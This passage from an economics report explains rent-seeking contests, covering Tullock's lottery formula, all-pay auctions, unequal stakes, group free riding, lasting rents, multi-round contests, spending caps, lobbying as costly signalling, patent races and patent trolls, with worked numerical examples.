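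Both contestants enter 64% of the time, and together they spend $120 million on a $100 million prize. Only one enters 32% of the time, spending $60 million, and neither enters 4% of the time. Average spending is $96 million, which is also the average value of the prize awarded. The paper also shows that making the contest more decisive can reduce average spending, because each contestant enters less often, even though those who enter spend more when effort counts for more.

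In 1994 Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries found other solutions for contests with r of 2 or more, using mixed strategies in which contestants choose their outlays at random from a finite set of amounts. David Pérez-Castrillo and Thierry Verdier had already proposed a solution in 1992 for r above 2, in which one contestant moves first and the others stay out. If r is 3, for example, someone who visibly commits about $53 million leaves a rival with no profitable reply, and keeps the other $47 million. Tullock accepted this solution but pointed out that something has to determine who moves first. Because people would have to act quickly, without careful thought, he expected costly mistakes, like one that he said had cost Sony $45 million.

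He was more sceptical of mixed strategies. If a rival chooses at random with the right probabilities, he argued, every amount in the mix yields the same expected profit, so there is no reason to choose at random oneself. If the rival doesn't, a good strategist can do better by guessing what the rival will do. He gave the example of Sam Houston, who retreated across Texas until the Mexican commander Santa Anna had got used to taking a siesta at noon, and then attacked in daylight.

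Houston's victory shows why predictable behaviour is dangerous, which seems to support mixed strategies. These strategies don't require anyone to choose at random. Tullock described the game theorist John Harsanyi's interpretation, in which people usually choose definite actions, but their opponents cannot know which and so have to think in probabilities. Tullock conceded that this might be better than any alternative.

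Tullock had a better objection to the 1994 solution. Its strategies generally left the contestants with a profit, so other people would want to join, and an earlier contest would have to decide who could take part. He argued that once spending on that contest is included, average spending should at least equal the prize. His argument implies that a solution with a fixed number of contestants is incomplete if outsiders can still enter.

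As late as 2001, Lockard and Tullock wrote in *Efficient Rent-Seeking* that they believed a logical solution existed but did not know what it was. By then, economists had found equilibria for the cases that had seemed impossible. However, the existence of these equilibria does not show that people competing for licences behave as they require.

### When the highest bidder always wins

As r rises without limit, the contestant who spends the most becomes certain to win. Economists call this limiting case an all-pay auction because the losers pay too. It could describe an official who gives a franchise to whichever firm spends the most on lobbying.

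No fixed set of bids is stable in such a contest. If one firm bids $40 million for a $100 million prize, its rival can win by bidding a dollar more. The first firm then has a reason to raise its bid. Once the bids approach $100 million, the firm that is behind does better to bid nothing. But then the other firm could have won with a bid of a few dollars, and if it bids that little, the first firm should bid again.

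Hillman and Samet showed that the contest nevertheless has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. When two firms compete, each bids a random amount between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. A bid of $30 million then wins 30% of the time and brings back $30 million on average. Every other bid in the range also breaks even, so neither firm can gain by bidding differently. The average bid is $50 million, so the two firms together spend $100 million on average.

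The result holds for any number of contestants. The probability that a contestant bids no more than x is

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1))

A bid of x wins if all n − 1 rivals bid less, which happens with probability x/V, so its expected prize is x. Each contestant spends V/n on average, for an expected total of V. As the number of contestants grows, small bids become much more common. With ten contestants and a $100 million prize, the average bid is $10 million, but half of all bids are below $200,000. Some potential contestants may stay out completely, as long as at least two remain.

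This is a strong reply to Fisher, who had argued that a rent need not attract spending of equal value. Personal connections or inside knowledge may well restrict a contest to a few insiders. Two insiders would together spend only half the prize's value in a lottery with r = 1, but in an all-pay auction they would spend all of it on average. Full dissipation therefore does not require free entry if the insiders are evenly matched and the highest bid always wins.

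Hillman and Samet acknowledged limits to their claim. If contestants dislike risk, they spend less than the prize is worth. A minimum bid also reduces spending, because contestants sometimes stay out. With a minimum of $20 million, two firms together spend an average of $96 million on the $100 million prize, and a very large number of firms would together spend close to $80 million. The model also applies only when one contestant gets everything, as with a monopoly or the site of a government facility. It does not fit politicians who give each lobby part of what it wants.

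Even when total spending equals the prize on average, it can be much higher or lower in a single contest. If the two firms bid $70 million and $60 million for a $100 million prize, they spend $130 million in total. The winner gains $30 million and the loser is out $60 million. If they bid $20 million and $35 million, they spend only $55 million. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculated that total spending exceeds the prize in 50% of contests between two bidders, falling to 44% as the number of bidders grows without limit.

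In equilibrium, the contestants' expected total spending cannot exceed the value of the prize. Anyone can stay out and lose nothing, so no contestant takes part expecting a loss. The contestants' expected profits add up to the value of the prize minus their expected total spending, and since no expected profit is negative, neither is this sum. The argument holds for every value of r, but it assumes that contestants judge their chances correctly and care only about the money. A single lobbying battle in which spending exceeds the prize is consistent with the theory, but repeated overspending by the same kinds of contestants would be evidence against one of these assumptions.

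### Why use this formula?

Tullock chose his formula for convenience, and other economists later worked out when it applies. According to Jia and colleagues, Skaperdas gave a set of axioms in 1996. Spending more must raise a contestant's own chance of winning and lower everyone else's. If two contestants swap the amounts they spend, they must also swap chances. Most importantly, the odds between any two contestants must not depend on what a third spends. Under these axioms, each contestant's chance is its share of the tickets in a raffle, where its number of tickets depends on its spending. If multiplying everyone's spending by the same number also leaves the chances unchanged, the number of tickets must be a power of spending, which gives Tullock's formula.

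This last condition resolves another of Tullock's worries about mixed strategies, that an American who calculated in dollars and a German who calculated in marks might get different answers. He blamed his exponent, but converting every amount into marks multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so the chances don't change. The answers can differ only if the smallest permitted bid is different in the two currencies.

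The condition about third parties is less convincing. Suppose two dairies and a steelmaker spend equal amounts lobbying for a tariff that only one can have. Tullock's formula gives each a one-third chance. But an official might choose first between dairy and steel, then between the dairies, a process the formula cannot describe. The steelmaker then has a one-half chance and each dairy a quarter, and if one dairy withdraws, all of its chance passes to the other.

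Tullock's formula also assumes that only the ratio of spending matters, which may be wrong. A contestant who spends $2 against a rival's $1 has the same odds as one who spends $2 million against $1 million. In alternative models, the odds depend on the difference between the two amounts, but these models are harder to work with because they often have no equilibrium in which each contestant spends a fixed amount.

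Another justification assumes that an official gives the prize to whoever performs best, and that performance depends on both effort and luck. For one particular distribution of luck, this gives exactly Tullock's formula, and a higher r means that luck matters less. The model is a natural fit for a hearing in which the better-prepared firm usually wins but the judge sometimes gets it wrong.

Neither the axioms nor this account of luck determines the value of r. Tullock guessed that values above 2 are unusual in practice, which would make the hardest part of his paradox mostly theoretical. But even with r below 2, firms could use up almost any share of the prize. Two evenly matched firms would use up 5 percent of it if r were 0.1 and 95 percent if r were 1.9.

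## What makes a contest more or less wasteful

In Tullock's basic model, identical contestants act alone, care only about their average gain and compete once. With r = 1, two contestants spend a total of $50 million competing for a $100 million prize. Most real contests differ in several ways, which can greatly raise or lower spending.

### Unequal stakes

A licence might be worth $100 million to a firm that already owns a factory and $25 million to one that would have to build its own. With r = 1 and stakes of V₁ and V₂, the first firm spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and the second spends V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)², for a total of V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂). In this example the firms spend $16 million and $4 million, a total of $20 million, and the first has an 80% chance of winning.

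The firm with less to gain, the underdog, spends little, so the favourite doesn't need to spend much to beat it. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) found that raising the underdog's stake makes both sides spend more, whereas raising the favourite's makes the underdog spend less. If the underdog's stake doubles from $25 million to $50 million, total spending rises to $33 million. If the favourite's stake doubles from $100 million to $200 million instead, the total rises only to $22 million, and the underdog cuts its spending to about $2.5 million.

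Unequal stakes also deter contenders with less to gain. When two firms are already spending $20 million between them, a third firm gains from its first dollar only if it has more than $20 million at stake. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) used this deterrence to explain why few contenders compete for political influence, and why they spend little compared with the value of the prizes.

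The effect is even stronger in an all-pay auction. Two firms with stakes of $100 million each would together spend $100 million on average, but firms with stakes of $100 million and $25 million would spend only $15.6 million. That is less than they would spend in the lottery, so a more decisive contest is not always more wasteful.

Total spending is an incomplete measure of waste here because it also matters who wins. *Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations* (Hurley, 1998) proposes measuring the share of the largest possible benefit that the contest delivers. In the lottery, the firm that values the prize at $25 million wins a fifth of the time, and each such win loses $75 million of value. That is an average loss of $15 million, which brings the total to $35 million once the $20 million of spending is added. With stakes of $100 million and $75 million, the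 total loss is nearly $54 million, slightly more than when both stakes are $100 million. This reasoning assumes that society benefits most when the prize goes to whoever values it most. That is doubtful for a monopoly, since the firm that values it most may be the one that would raise prices furthest.

If the winner can sell the prize, it will end up with the firm that values it most. But Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, explain that resale also gives the weaker firm more to gain from winning. If the two firms would split the gains from a sale equally, the $25 million firm could resell the licence for $62.5 million. Each firm would then be $62.5 million better off winning than losing, and together they would spend $31 million, slightly less than the $35 million lost without resale. If the licence were worth only $10 million to the weaker firm,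 though, resale would raise the total loss from about $17 million to $27.5 million.

### Groups that share a benefit

A tariff protects every producer in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it. Suppose two groups of ten firms want opposite rules, and each firm gains $10 million if its side wins. Each firm pays the full amount of its own contribution but considers only its own $10 million gain. Each group therefore spends as much as a single contestant with a $10 million stake, which is $2.5 million, for a total of $5 million. If each group could force its members to pay, it would act like a single contestant with a $100 million stake, and total spending would be $50 million.

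*Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* (Ursprung 1990) showed that when groups compete for benefits their members share, total spending is less than the average stake of an individual contender. Making the groups larger therefore does not raise spending if each member's gain stays the same.

When some members of a group have more to gain than others, the member with the most to gain does all the group's spending. It spends until another dollar would bring it only a dollar of expected benefit. That dollar would bring any other member less, so the others spend nothing. Suppose one firm in each group gains $55 million and the other nine gain $5 million each. Each group's combined gain is still $100 million, but total spending rises from $5 million to $27.5 million. The waste therefore depends on how concentrated the benefits are as well as on their total size.

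When groups compete for money that the winners must divide, such as a subsidy, the way they divide it affects how much the groups spend competing (Nitzan 1991). If two groups of ten compete for $100 million and the winners share it equally, each member again has $10 million at stake and total spending is $5 million. If the winners instead divide it in proportion to what each contributed, a rule that seems fair within each group, members no longer gain by free riding. All twenty people then in effect compete individually, and they spend $95 million.

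### Risk and divisible prizes

Contestants who dislike risk have a reason to spend less, because they may lose everything they spend. If two firms each own $100 million, compete for a $100 million prize, and care equally about every doubling of their wealth, they spend about $45 million in total, rather than the $50 million they would spend if they were indifferent to risk. If they own only $50 million each, they spend about $36 million in total.

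Greater risk aversion does not always reduce spending. Kahana and Klunover (2014), in *Rent Seeking and the Excess Burden of Taxation*, note that Hillman and Katz found in 1984 that it does under one common description of attitudes to risk, but that the effect is ambiguous under others. Spending an extra dollar makes losing less likely but more painful, and either effect can be stronger.

Many prizes can be divided, as when a government splits a budget among regions. Contestants who care only about average gains treat a 30% share the same as a 30% chance of winning everything, so they spend the same amount on either. Hillman and Long point out that contestants who dislike risk treat the two differently. In the example of the two firms, dividing the prize in proportion to spending removes the risk, which raises total spending back to $50 million.

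In another model of divisible prizes, contestants spend more than the full amount of a small prize. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, assume that each additional dollar of the prize is worth less to a contestant than the one before, while each dollar spent costs the same. With r = 1, the dissipation rate is (n − 1)/n times the value of the last dollar in each contestant's share. Suppose two contestants value a share of z million dollars at 2√z million. Together they would spend $5 million competing for a $50 million prize, but $400,000 competing for a $320,000 prize.

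The second result requires the contestants to value the last dollar of the prize at more than two dollars of their own money. That makes little sense if the prize is cash. It is more plausible if the prize is something that money can't easily buy, such as a change in policy, but then its dollar value is hard to determine. Dickson and his co-authors recognize part of this problem and propose a measure of dissipation based on lost well-being. By that measure, the expected loss never exceeds the largest benefit the contestants could have had.

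### Rents that last

A licence may bring in money for decades, but its holder could lose it to a rival at the next review, or the government could open the market to everyone. Aidt and Hillman (2008), in *Enduring Rents*, asked whether this insecurity reduces the waste. In their model, the holder keeps the rent for another year with probability k. If the holder loses it, the government abolishes it for that year with probability z, and otherwise holds a new contest. An abolished rent stays abolished each following year with the same probability z. If each contest uses up the full value of what the winner can expect to keep, the total cost in today's money is

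A(1 − δz) / [(1 − δ)(1 − δkz)]

where A is the rent's annual value and δ is the value today of a dollar next year.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a licence that earns $10 million a year is worth $100 million if the holder can never lose it, and the contestants spend all of that at the start. If the holder instead has an 80% chance of keeping it each year, and the government always holds a new contest when the holder loses it, the first contest uses up only $35.7 million, because the winner will probably not keep the licence for long. But the later contests cost another $64.3 million in today's money, so insecurity alone spreads the waste over time and leaves the total at $100 million.

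Abolishing the licence reduces the total cost, but reforms that later governments can easily reverse save much less. The total is $35.7 million if the government permanently abolishes the licence whenever a holder loses it, and $86 million if an abolished licence has an even chance of coming back each year.

How secure an old privilege is affects the case for repealing it. Repealing a completely secure rent ends the deadweight loss but recovers none of what was spent on winning and keeping it. When people are still competing for a rent, a lasting repeal also prevents future spending on the contest. Aidt and Hillman conclude that society benefits when governments cannot credibly promise to protect a rent. Businesses usually regard such unreliability as a defect, which it is for ordinary investment.

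### Contests with many rounds

Patent disputes and campaigns for office often take many rounds to settle. An early win can discourage the loser, which lets the leader spend less too. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 million franchise that goes to whoever wins two out of three hearings, and that each hearing is a lottery with r = 1. Each firm spends $16.4 million on the first hearing. For the winner, winning the second hearing is worth $75 million more than losing it, because a win secures the franchise and a loss leads to a deciding hearing from which the firm expects to gain $25 million after its spending. For the loser of the first hearing, the difference is only $25 million. The leader therefore spends about $14 million on the second hearing and the other firm less than $5 million.

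On average, the firms spend $64 million over the whole contest, which is more than the $50 million they would spend on a single hearing but well below the value of the prize. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, proved that even in an extremely long best-of series, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize. They attribute this to a property they call exchangeability, which means that only the number of past wins matters and not their order, so an early win keeps counting for the rest of the contest.

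If the franchise instead goes to the first firm to win two hearings in a row, average total spending rises to $68 million. The firm that lost the last hearing can take the lead by winning the next one, so it has $47 million at stake in that hearing instead of $25 million, and spends $10.5 million on it instead of less than $5 million. As the required winning streak gets longer, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

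Deng and his co-authors also found the exact condition for almost full dissipation, which they call transient dominance. Both contestants must be nearly certain to fall, at some point, into a position where their remaining prospects are worth almost nothing. If each has at least a 99% chance of seeing their prospects drop at some point to 1% of the prize or less, total spending is more than 96% of the prize. Nobody receives anything until the contest ends, so a contestant who will almost certainly pass through a nearly worthless position cannot expect much profit at the start. Conversely, any contest that uses up almost the whole prize must meet this condition.

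A lead can be fragile because of the rules or because circumstances change. In one example, a new technology sometimes gives the weaker firm another chance, which keeps both firms spending. A dispute over regulation that reopens after every election might work the same way. But the model assumes that contestants can afford to continue and don't mind waiting for the prize, while real firms can run out of money or patience.

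### Opposition and sabotage

The people who would pay for a rent may also spend money to stop it. When the good's price rises from $10 to $11 in the earlier example, the protected sellers gain $90 million and the buyers lose $95 million. If a single seller asks for the rule and nobody objects, it might get the rule almost for free, and society loses only the $5 million triangle. If the buyers unite to fight the rule in a lottery with r = 1, the two sides spend $46 million in total. The buyers block the rule slightly more than half the time and are better off on average than if they had not fought, but the expected cost to society, including the chance that the rule passes and creates the triangle, is nearly $49 million.

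Opposition adds much less to total spending when sellers are already competing with one another. Ten firms would spend $81 million trying to become the one protected seller, and opposition from a united group of buyers would raise the total to only about $82 million.

Buyers are seldom united, though. If ten million of them stand to lose $9.50 each, free riding keeps the two sides' total spending below $10, and the seller almost always wins. A contest can therefore waste very little and still have a bad result. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (2001), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, found that the public does so little rent seeking for public goods that votes probably better explain why governments provide them.

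Sabotage is spending that makes someone else's effort less effective. Aidt and Hillman note that it can increase dissipation. Contestants have the strongest incentive to sabotage when they have few rivals because, as Hillman and Long explain, sabotage helps everyone who competes against the victim. Eliminating one of ten equal contestants for a $100 million prize raises each remaining contestant's chance of winning from 10% to about 11%, which is worth about $1.1 million to each. With only two contestants, eliminating one raises the other's chance from 50% to 100%, which is worth $50 million.

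People may even sabotage their own side. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, consider two regions competing for an airport that would bring jobs to some residents and noise to others. They find two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the resident of each region with the most to gain spends money to attract the airport, and in the other, the resident of each region with the most to lose spends money to keep it away. Everyone else free rides, so a region's spending may not reflect what most of its residents want.

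Effort can also weaken a rival without anyone intending sabotage. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) use "suppression" for contests in which extra effort by the bigger spender makes the rival's next dollar less effective. Strong patent protection may have this effect on a research race. In the opposite case, "empowerment", the bigger spender's effort makes the rival's next dollar more effective, perhaps because research findings leak. Tullock's formula always produces suppression, so they replaced it with one that allows both.

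They found that total spending is highest when suppression is moderate. In one numerical example, two contestants use up 25% of the prize when neither side's effort affects how well the other's works. As suppression grows, getting ahead becomes more valuable, and dissipation rises to 50%. Beyond that point no fixed level of effort is stable, so the contestants choose their effort at random. At twice that level of suppression, average dissipation is back to 25%. This peak may be specific to their formula. When two equal contestants compete under Tullock's formula, dissipation rises with r until it reaches 100%, and it is still 100% on average in the all-pay auction.

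### Limits on spending

Capping what each lobbyist may spend can increase total spending, as Che and Gale (1998) showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. Suppose the prize in an all-pay auction is worth $100 million to one lobbyist and $25 million to the other. With no cap, the second lobbyist bids nothing three times out of four, because it knows the first can easily outbid it. Together they spend $15.6 million on average.

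Now suppose nobody may spend more than $12 million. The favourite can no longer outspend an underdog who spends the maximum, and the underdog can get an even chance at $25 million by spending $12 million, so both spend the maximum. Total spending rises to $24 million, and the underdog wins half the time instead of one time in eight.

| Cap on each lobbyist | Average total spending | Favourite's chance of winning |
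|---|---|---|
| None | $15.6 million | 87.5% |
| $20 million | $15.6 million | 87.5% |
| $12 million | $24 million | 50% |
| $5 million | $10 million | 50% |

In this example, only caps between about $7.8 million and $12.5 million raise total spending. The paradox also depends on the highest bidder always winning. In a lottery with r = 1, the same lobbyists spend $20 million without a cap. A cap of $10 million cuts the favourite's spending from $16 million to $10 million and raises the underdog's from $4 million to $5.8 million, so the total drops to $15.8 million.

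Other changes to the model also remove the paradox. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, pointed out that lobbyists can often exceed a cap by paying a fine or using a less efficient method. After Israel's 1999 election, for example, the winning candidate's party was fined $3.2 million for raising $1.2 million illegally. In their version, a cap lowers contributions but leaves the lobbyists' total cost, including fines and extra effort, unchanged. Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying*, found that if the politician already prefers one side's policy, tightening a cap that restricts spending always lowers expected contributions. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap always reduces the total expected before the prize's value to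 each side is known.

A cap may also encourage more groups to form. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reports that American states that limited contributions from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, ended up with more of these committees, except where the limits were very strict. That fits the idea that caps draw in weaker contestants, although the number of committees does not measure how much they spend.

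A cap is more likely to reduce lobbying than to increase it. But Che and Gale's result suggests that it may not reduce lobbying when one side has much more at stake and the decision reliably goes to whoever spends the most.

| Feature | Effect on total spending | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal stakes | Lower | The underdog holds back, so the favourite can too |
| Resale of the prize | Higher when stakes are unequal | The weaker contestant can win the prize and sell it |
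| Benefits shared by a group | Lower | Members count only their own gain |
| Group prize divided by contribution | Higher than with equal shares | Free riding no longer pays |
| Dislike of risk | Usually lower | Spending makes a loss more painful |
| Insecure rents | Lower at first, unchanged over time | Later contests use up the rest |
| Lasting abolition of a rent | Lower | It prevents future contests |
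| Many rounds in which early wins keep counting | Always short of the full prize | Those who fall behind give up |
| Many rounds in which leads are fragile | Close to the full prize | Those who fall behind can still recover |
| United opposition | Higher, especially if the rent had only one seeker | Those who would pay spend money too |
| Sabotage | Can be higher | Contestants also spend to weaken rivals |
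| Suppression | Rises, then falls, in one model | Getting ahead pays more, until effort becomes unpredictable |
| Spending caps | Usually lower, sometimes higher in an all-pay auction | A cap stops the favourite from pulling ahead |

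## When competing for a privilege produces something useful

In the contest models, effort only changes who wins, but real competition sometimes also produces something useful. Lobbyists may bring officials facts they did not have, and firms racing for a patent may develop a new medicine. When this happens, the contestants' total spending overstates the waste, sometimes by a lot.

### Why an official might believe a lobbyist

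Suppose a regulator would exempt a firm from a new rule if complying would cost the firm $50 million, but not if it would cost $10 million. Only the firm knows which is true. If asking is free, every firm will claim $50 million and the regulator learns nothing. Now suppose asking requires a $12 million campaign of studies, lawyers and hearings. A firm with $10 million at stake won't pay that even if it is sure to succeed, but a firm with $50 million at stake will. A firm can therefore make its claim credible by mounting the campaign, which economists call signalling.

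Here, a campaign persuades because it is expensive, so one built on worthless studies would work as well as one built on good studies if it cost as much.

Free advice can be credible too, if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Grossman and Helpman (2001), in *Special Interest Politics*, work out how near. Suppose a regulator wants to set a pollution limit at the safe level, which is either 10 or 20 units, and the industry wants a limit 4 units higher. When the safe level is 10, the industry's ideal is 14. Telling the truth gets it a limit of 10, which is 4 units too low, and lying gets it 20, which is 6 units too high, so it tells the truth. If it wanted 6 extra units, it would lie. The dividing line is half the gap between the two possible levels, which is 5 units here.

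Information does less good when one side's gain is the other side's loss. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, give the example of an interest group that endorses a candidate. If everything its members stand to gain comes from other voters, the endorsement does not affect the election, because the other voters treat it as a warning. This limits the argument that lobbying is useful because it provides information, since rent-seeking theory is mainly about pure transfers.

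### A lobbying game with real lobbyists

Potters and van Winden (2000), in *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, tested the logic of costly messages on 142 students and 30 professionals, mainly public affairs and public relations officers. In each round, a sender saw a disk that was white with probability two-thirds and black otherwise. The sender could then pay to send a message naming a colour to a receiver, who could not see the disk and had to choose between two options. The sender always preferred the second option. The receiver preferred it only if the disk was black, and would choose the first if she knew nothing about the colour.

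In one version, a message cost 1.5 guilders. Getting the second option was worth 2 guilders to a sender with a white disk and 4 guilders to one with a black disk. In the equilibrium that Potters and van Winden consider most plausible, senders with black disks always send a message, and those with white disks bluff by sending one a quarter of the time. The receiver goes along with three messages in four, so a bluffer expects to gain 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 guilders, just enough to cover the message. In the other version, a message cost only 0.5 guilders, and the receiver should go along with just one message in four.

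Senders bluff just often enough that the receiver does equally well, on average, by acting on a message or ignoring it, so the messages gain her nothing. When a message costs 1.5 guilders, the sender is half a guilder better off per round after paying for the messages. Both would earn more if senders never bluffed, but a sender with a white disk has an incentive to bluff.

The participants behaved roughly like this, although their messages carried less information than the theory predicts. Senders sent messages 73% of the time when the disk was black and 46% when it was white. Receivers chose the second option after 39% of messages and 7% of silences. Expensive messages succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 27% for cheap ones. Senders also bluffed less when messages were expensive, which the theory does not predict.

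Lobbyists' professional codes prohibit misleading people, yet the professionals bluffed 46% of the time, as often as the students. They were better at sending a message when the disk was black. A fifth of the professional senders, only three people, sent a message whenever the disk was black and never when it was white, compared with 4% of the students.

The experiment shows that expensive messages can convey information, but it doesn't show that most lobbying does. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reviews the evidence on lobbying as information and as an exchange of favours, and finds that crucial questions about both remain open.

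### What the information costs

In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculated how much of the benefit of recognition people use up in proving what they are. In the textbook case, being recognized as someone of ability θ is worth θ, and a signal of size a costs a/θ, so the same signal costs abler people less. To stand out from the people just below, someone of ability t has to send a slightly bigger signal than they do. One more unit of recognition is worth 1, and each unit of signal costs 1/t, so the signal must grow at the rate t. Adding up these increases from zero to θ gives a signal of θ²/2, which costs θ/2, or half of what the recognition is worth.

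More generally, if the benefit grows with ability to the power β, and the cost of any given signal shrinks with ability to the power σ, the wasted share is

β / (β + σ)

The share does not depend on how much is at stake or how hard the signal is to send. If a test becomes harder for everyone in the same way, people signal less, but their total cost stays the same. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, costs that rise more steeply with effort have the same effect as a lower r and reduce the waste.

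The two models give exactly the same wasted share in one case. If N people compete for a single prize by signalling, their abilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and σ is 1, the wasted share is (N − 1)/N, as in Tullock's lottery with r = 1. Ten contestants therefore use up 90% of the prize in either model. But the signalling contest gives the prize to the most able contestant, while the lottery picks one of ten identical contestants at random.

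Whether finding the most able people is worth that much waste depends on what others do with the information. In Frankel and Kartik's example, employers invest more in workers they believe are more able. Suppose a worker's value rises with the square of ability, and abilities are again spread evenly from zero. Employers who can't tell workers apart and treat them all as average still get 75% of the value they would get with full knowledge, so signalling is worthwhile only if it wastes less than the other 25%. Signalling does better when abilities vary more, because treating everyone as average then loses more value.

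A rent-seeking theorist can accept all of this and still object to the spending. The regulator in the first example needs to know which firms have $50 million at stake, but does not need them to use up $12 million of lawyers' time. A $12 million application fee would sort the firms equally well, and the money would be a transfer to the treasury. The lobbies might also prefer a cheaper method. According to an Independent Institute review of Grossman and Helpman's book, competition can force lobbies to pay for information that improves legislation, even though they end up worse off than if lobbying were illegal. The stronger defence of the spending is that the studies sometimes contain facts officials could not easily get elsewhere, which a fee would not produce.

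### Patent races

A patent is a government-granted monopoly, and to the competitors, a patent race can look just like a lobbying contest. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) sets out conditions under which the two are the same game. Unlike a lobbying contest, though, a patent race also produces an invention that benefits other people.

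Competition for a privilege can be wasteful even when it produces something useful. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race in which each firm pays for its research at the start. A firm that spends more is more likely to make a discovery at any given moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. In this model, even if the patent is worth as much to its owner as the invention is to society, each firm spends too much because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances, and too many firms join.

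Suppose a patent is worth $100 million on the day of the discovery, and the value today of a future discovery shrinks by about 10% for each year of waiting. A laboratory costs $10 million to set up and takes ten years, on average, to make the discovery. With n laboratories, the prospect of the patent is worth $100 million × n/(n + 1) today, and each laboratory has an equal chance of getting it. Laboratories keep joining until there are nine, when each one's chance at the patent is worth $10 million, the same as its setup cost.

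| Laboratories | Average wait | Net value if the invention is worth $100 million to society | Net value if it is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | $40 million | $490 million |
| 2 | 5 years | $47 million | $647 million |
| 4 | 2.5 years | $40 million | $760 million |
| 9 | 13 months | $0 | $810 million |

If society values the invention at $100 million, two laboratories are best, and a race among nine uses up the whole gain. About $1.1 million of the ninth laboratory's expected prize is value it adds by making the discovery happen sooner. The other $8.9 million comes from lowering the other eight laboratories' chances of winning. But if the invention is worth $1 billion to society, because buyers and later inventors benefit as well as the owner, nine laboratories are best.

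In 1980 Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that an industry may spend too much on research in total and still reduce its costs too little, because many firms are paying to learn the same thing.

The rent-seeking argument is strongest when a patent is worth more to its owner than to society. A drug barely different from an existing one may earn $100 million a year, mostly by taking sales from the older drug. A race to patent it is close to a contest for a transfer, even though the competitors are doing scientific research. Most patents probably fall between this and the billion-dollar invention, so it makes little sense to call patent races in general wasteful or productive.

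### Patents without inventions

Rent seeking is easier to identify when the invention already exists. Some companies, which critics call patent trolls, buy patents, make no products, and demand licence fees from firms that do. Bergin (2016) notes in *The Impact of Non-Practising Entities on Investment in R&D* that much of the recent work on these companies has focused on rent seeking through the courts.

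Suppose a company claims that a retailer's website infringes its patent. The claim has one chance in ten of succeeding, but the retailer would have to spend $3 million to defend itself. If the company offers a licence for $1 million, the retailer will probably pay, however weak the claim is. The $1 million is a transfer. The waste is the time both sides spend on such claims, plus any products that firms don't launch because they expect more claims.

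Vague patents make this easier because it is hard to know in advance what they cover. *Rent-Seeking and Innovation* attributes the problem to American rules that allowed very vague claims. It also describes "submarine" patents, a legal device for prolonging protection, in which an applicant could keep a patent pending and out of sight until an industry depended on the technology.

James Bessen and Michael Meurer used a survey of companies to estimate that disputes with non-practising entities cost American defendants $29 billion in 2011. This figure includes legal costs as well as settlements and licence fees, which are transfers rather than waste, but leaves out indirect losses such as delayed products. The social cost could therefore be lower or higher.

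There is a respectable defence of these companies. A small inventor may be unable to afford a lawsuit against a large manufacturer, but can sell the patent to someone who can. If the price reflects the fees the buyer will collect, inventing becomes more rewarding. Bergin examines what such companies contribute to research when nobody disputes who owns a patent or whether it is valid, the case in which this defence is strongest.

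Much depends on whom the companies sue and where the money goes. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers (2019) compared firms that non-practising entities sued with firms they did not sue. The targets tended to have a lot of cash, even when it came from a business unrelated to the patent. A company that was mainly enforcing good patents would have no obvious reason to care about that unrelated business. Firms that settled or lost innovated less afterwards, and there was little sign that the proceeds reached the original inventors.

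### When unproductive work replaces harmful work

In 1982, the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a broader category than rent seeking. Directly unproductive profit-seeking, as he called it, is any activity that earns someone an income but adds nothing to the supply of goods and services. It includes lobbying for a tariff, evading one, and competing for import licences. All of these activities, including rent seeking, can help a country if they draw people out of harmful work.

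Suppose a country puts a 50% tariff on finished cars but lets in kits of parts duty-free. A factory with 1,000 workers spends $100 million a year on kits and assembles cars that the country could import for $80 million. Because of the tariff, the cars sell for $120 million domestically, which leaves $20 million for wages. Each worker earns $20,000, but the country pays foreigners $20 million more than it would if it imported the finished cars and the workers stayed at home.

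If 500 of them leave to compete for an import licence, the country buys $50 million of kits and $40 million of finished cars. It saves $10 million a year, even though those 500 people now produce nothing. The country would gain more if they farmed instead. If each produced $20,000 worth of food a year, the total gain would be $20 million. Repealing the tariff so that all 1,000 could farm would raise it to $40 million.

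The paradox arises only where a distortion, such as the tariff on cars, already exists. Most rent seekers are presumably lawyers, managers and engineers who could do useful work elsewhere, so Bhagwati's case looks like an exception, though perhaps a common one in heavily protected economies.

His category also includes lobbying against bad rules. Suppose buyers spend $2 million to get the rule in this report's opening example repealed, which causes a deadweight loss of $5 million a year. Their campaign produces nothing anyone can buy, but it pays for itself within five months. Tullock would still count the $2 million as a cost of letting governments grant such privileges, because the buyers would not have had to spend it if the rule had never existed. Both views are right, since the campaign was worthwhile once the rule was in place, but the country would have been better off with neither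 the rule nor the campaign.

### Whose waste?

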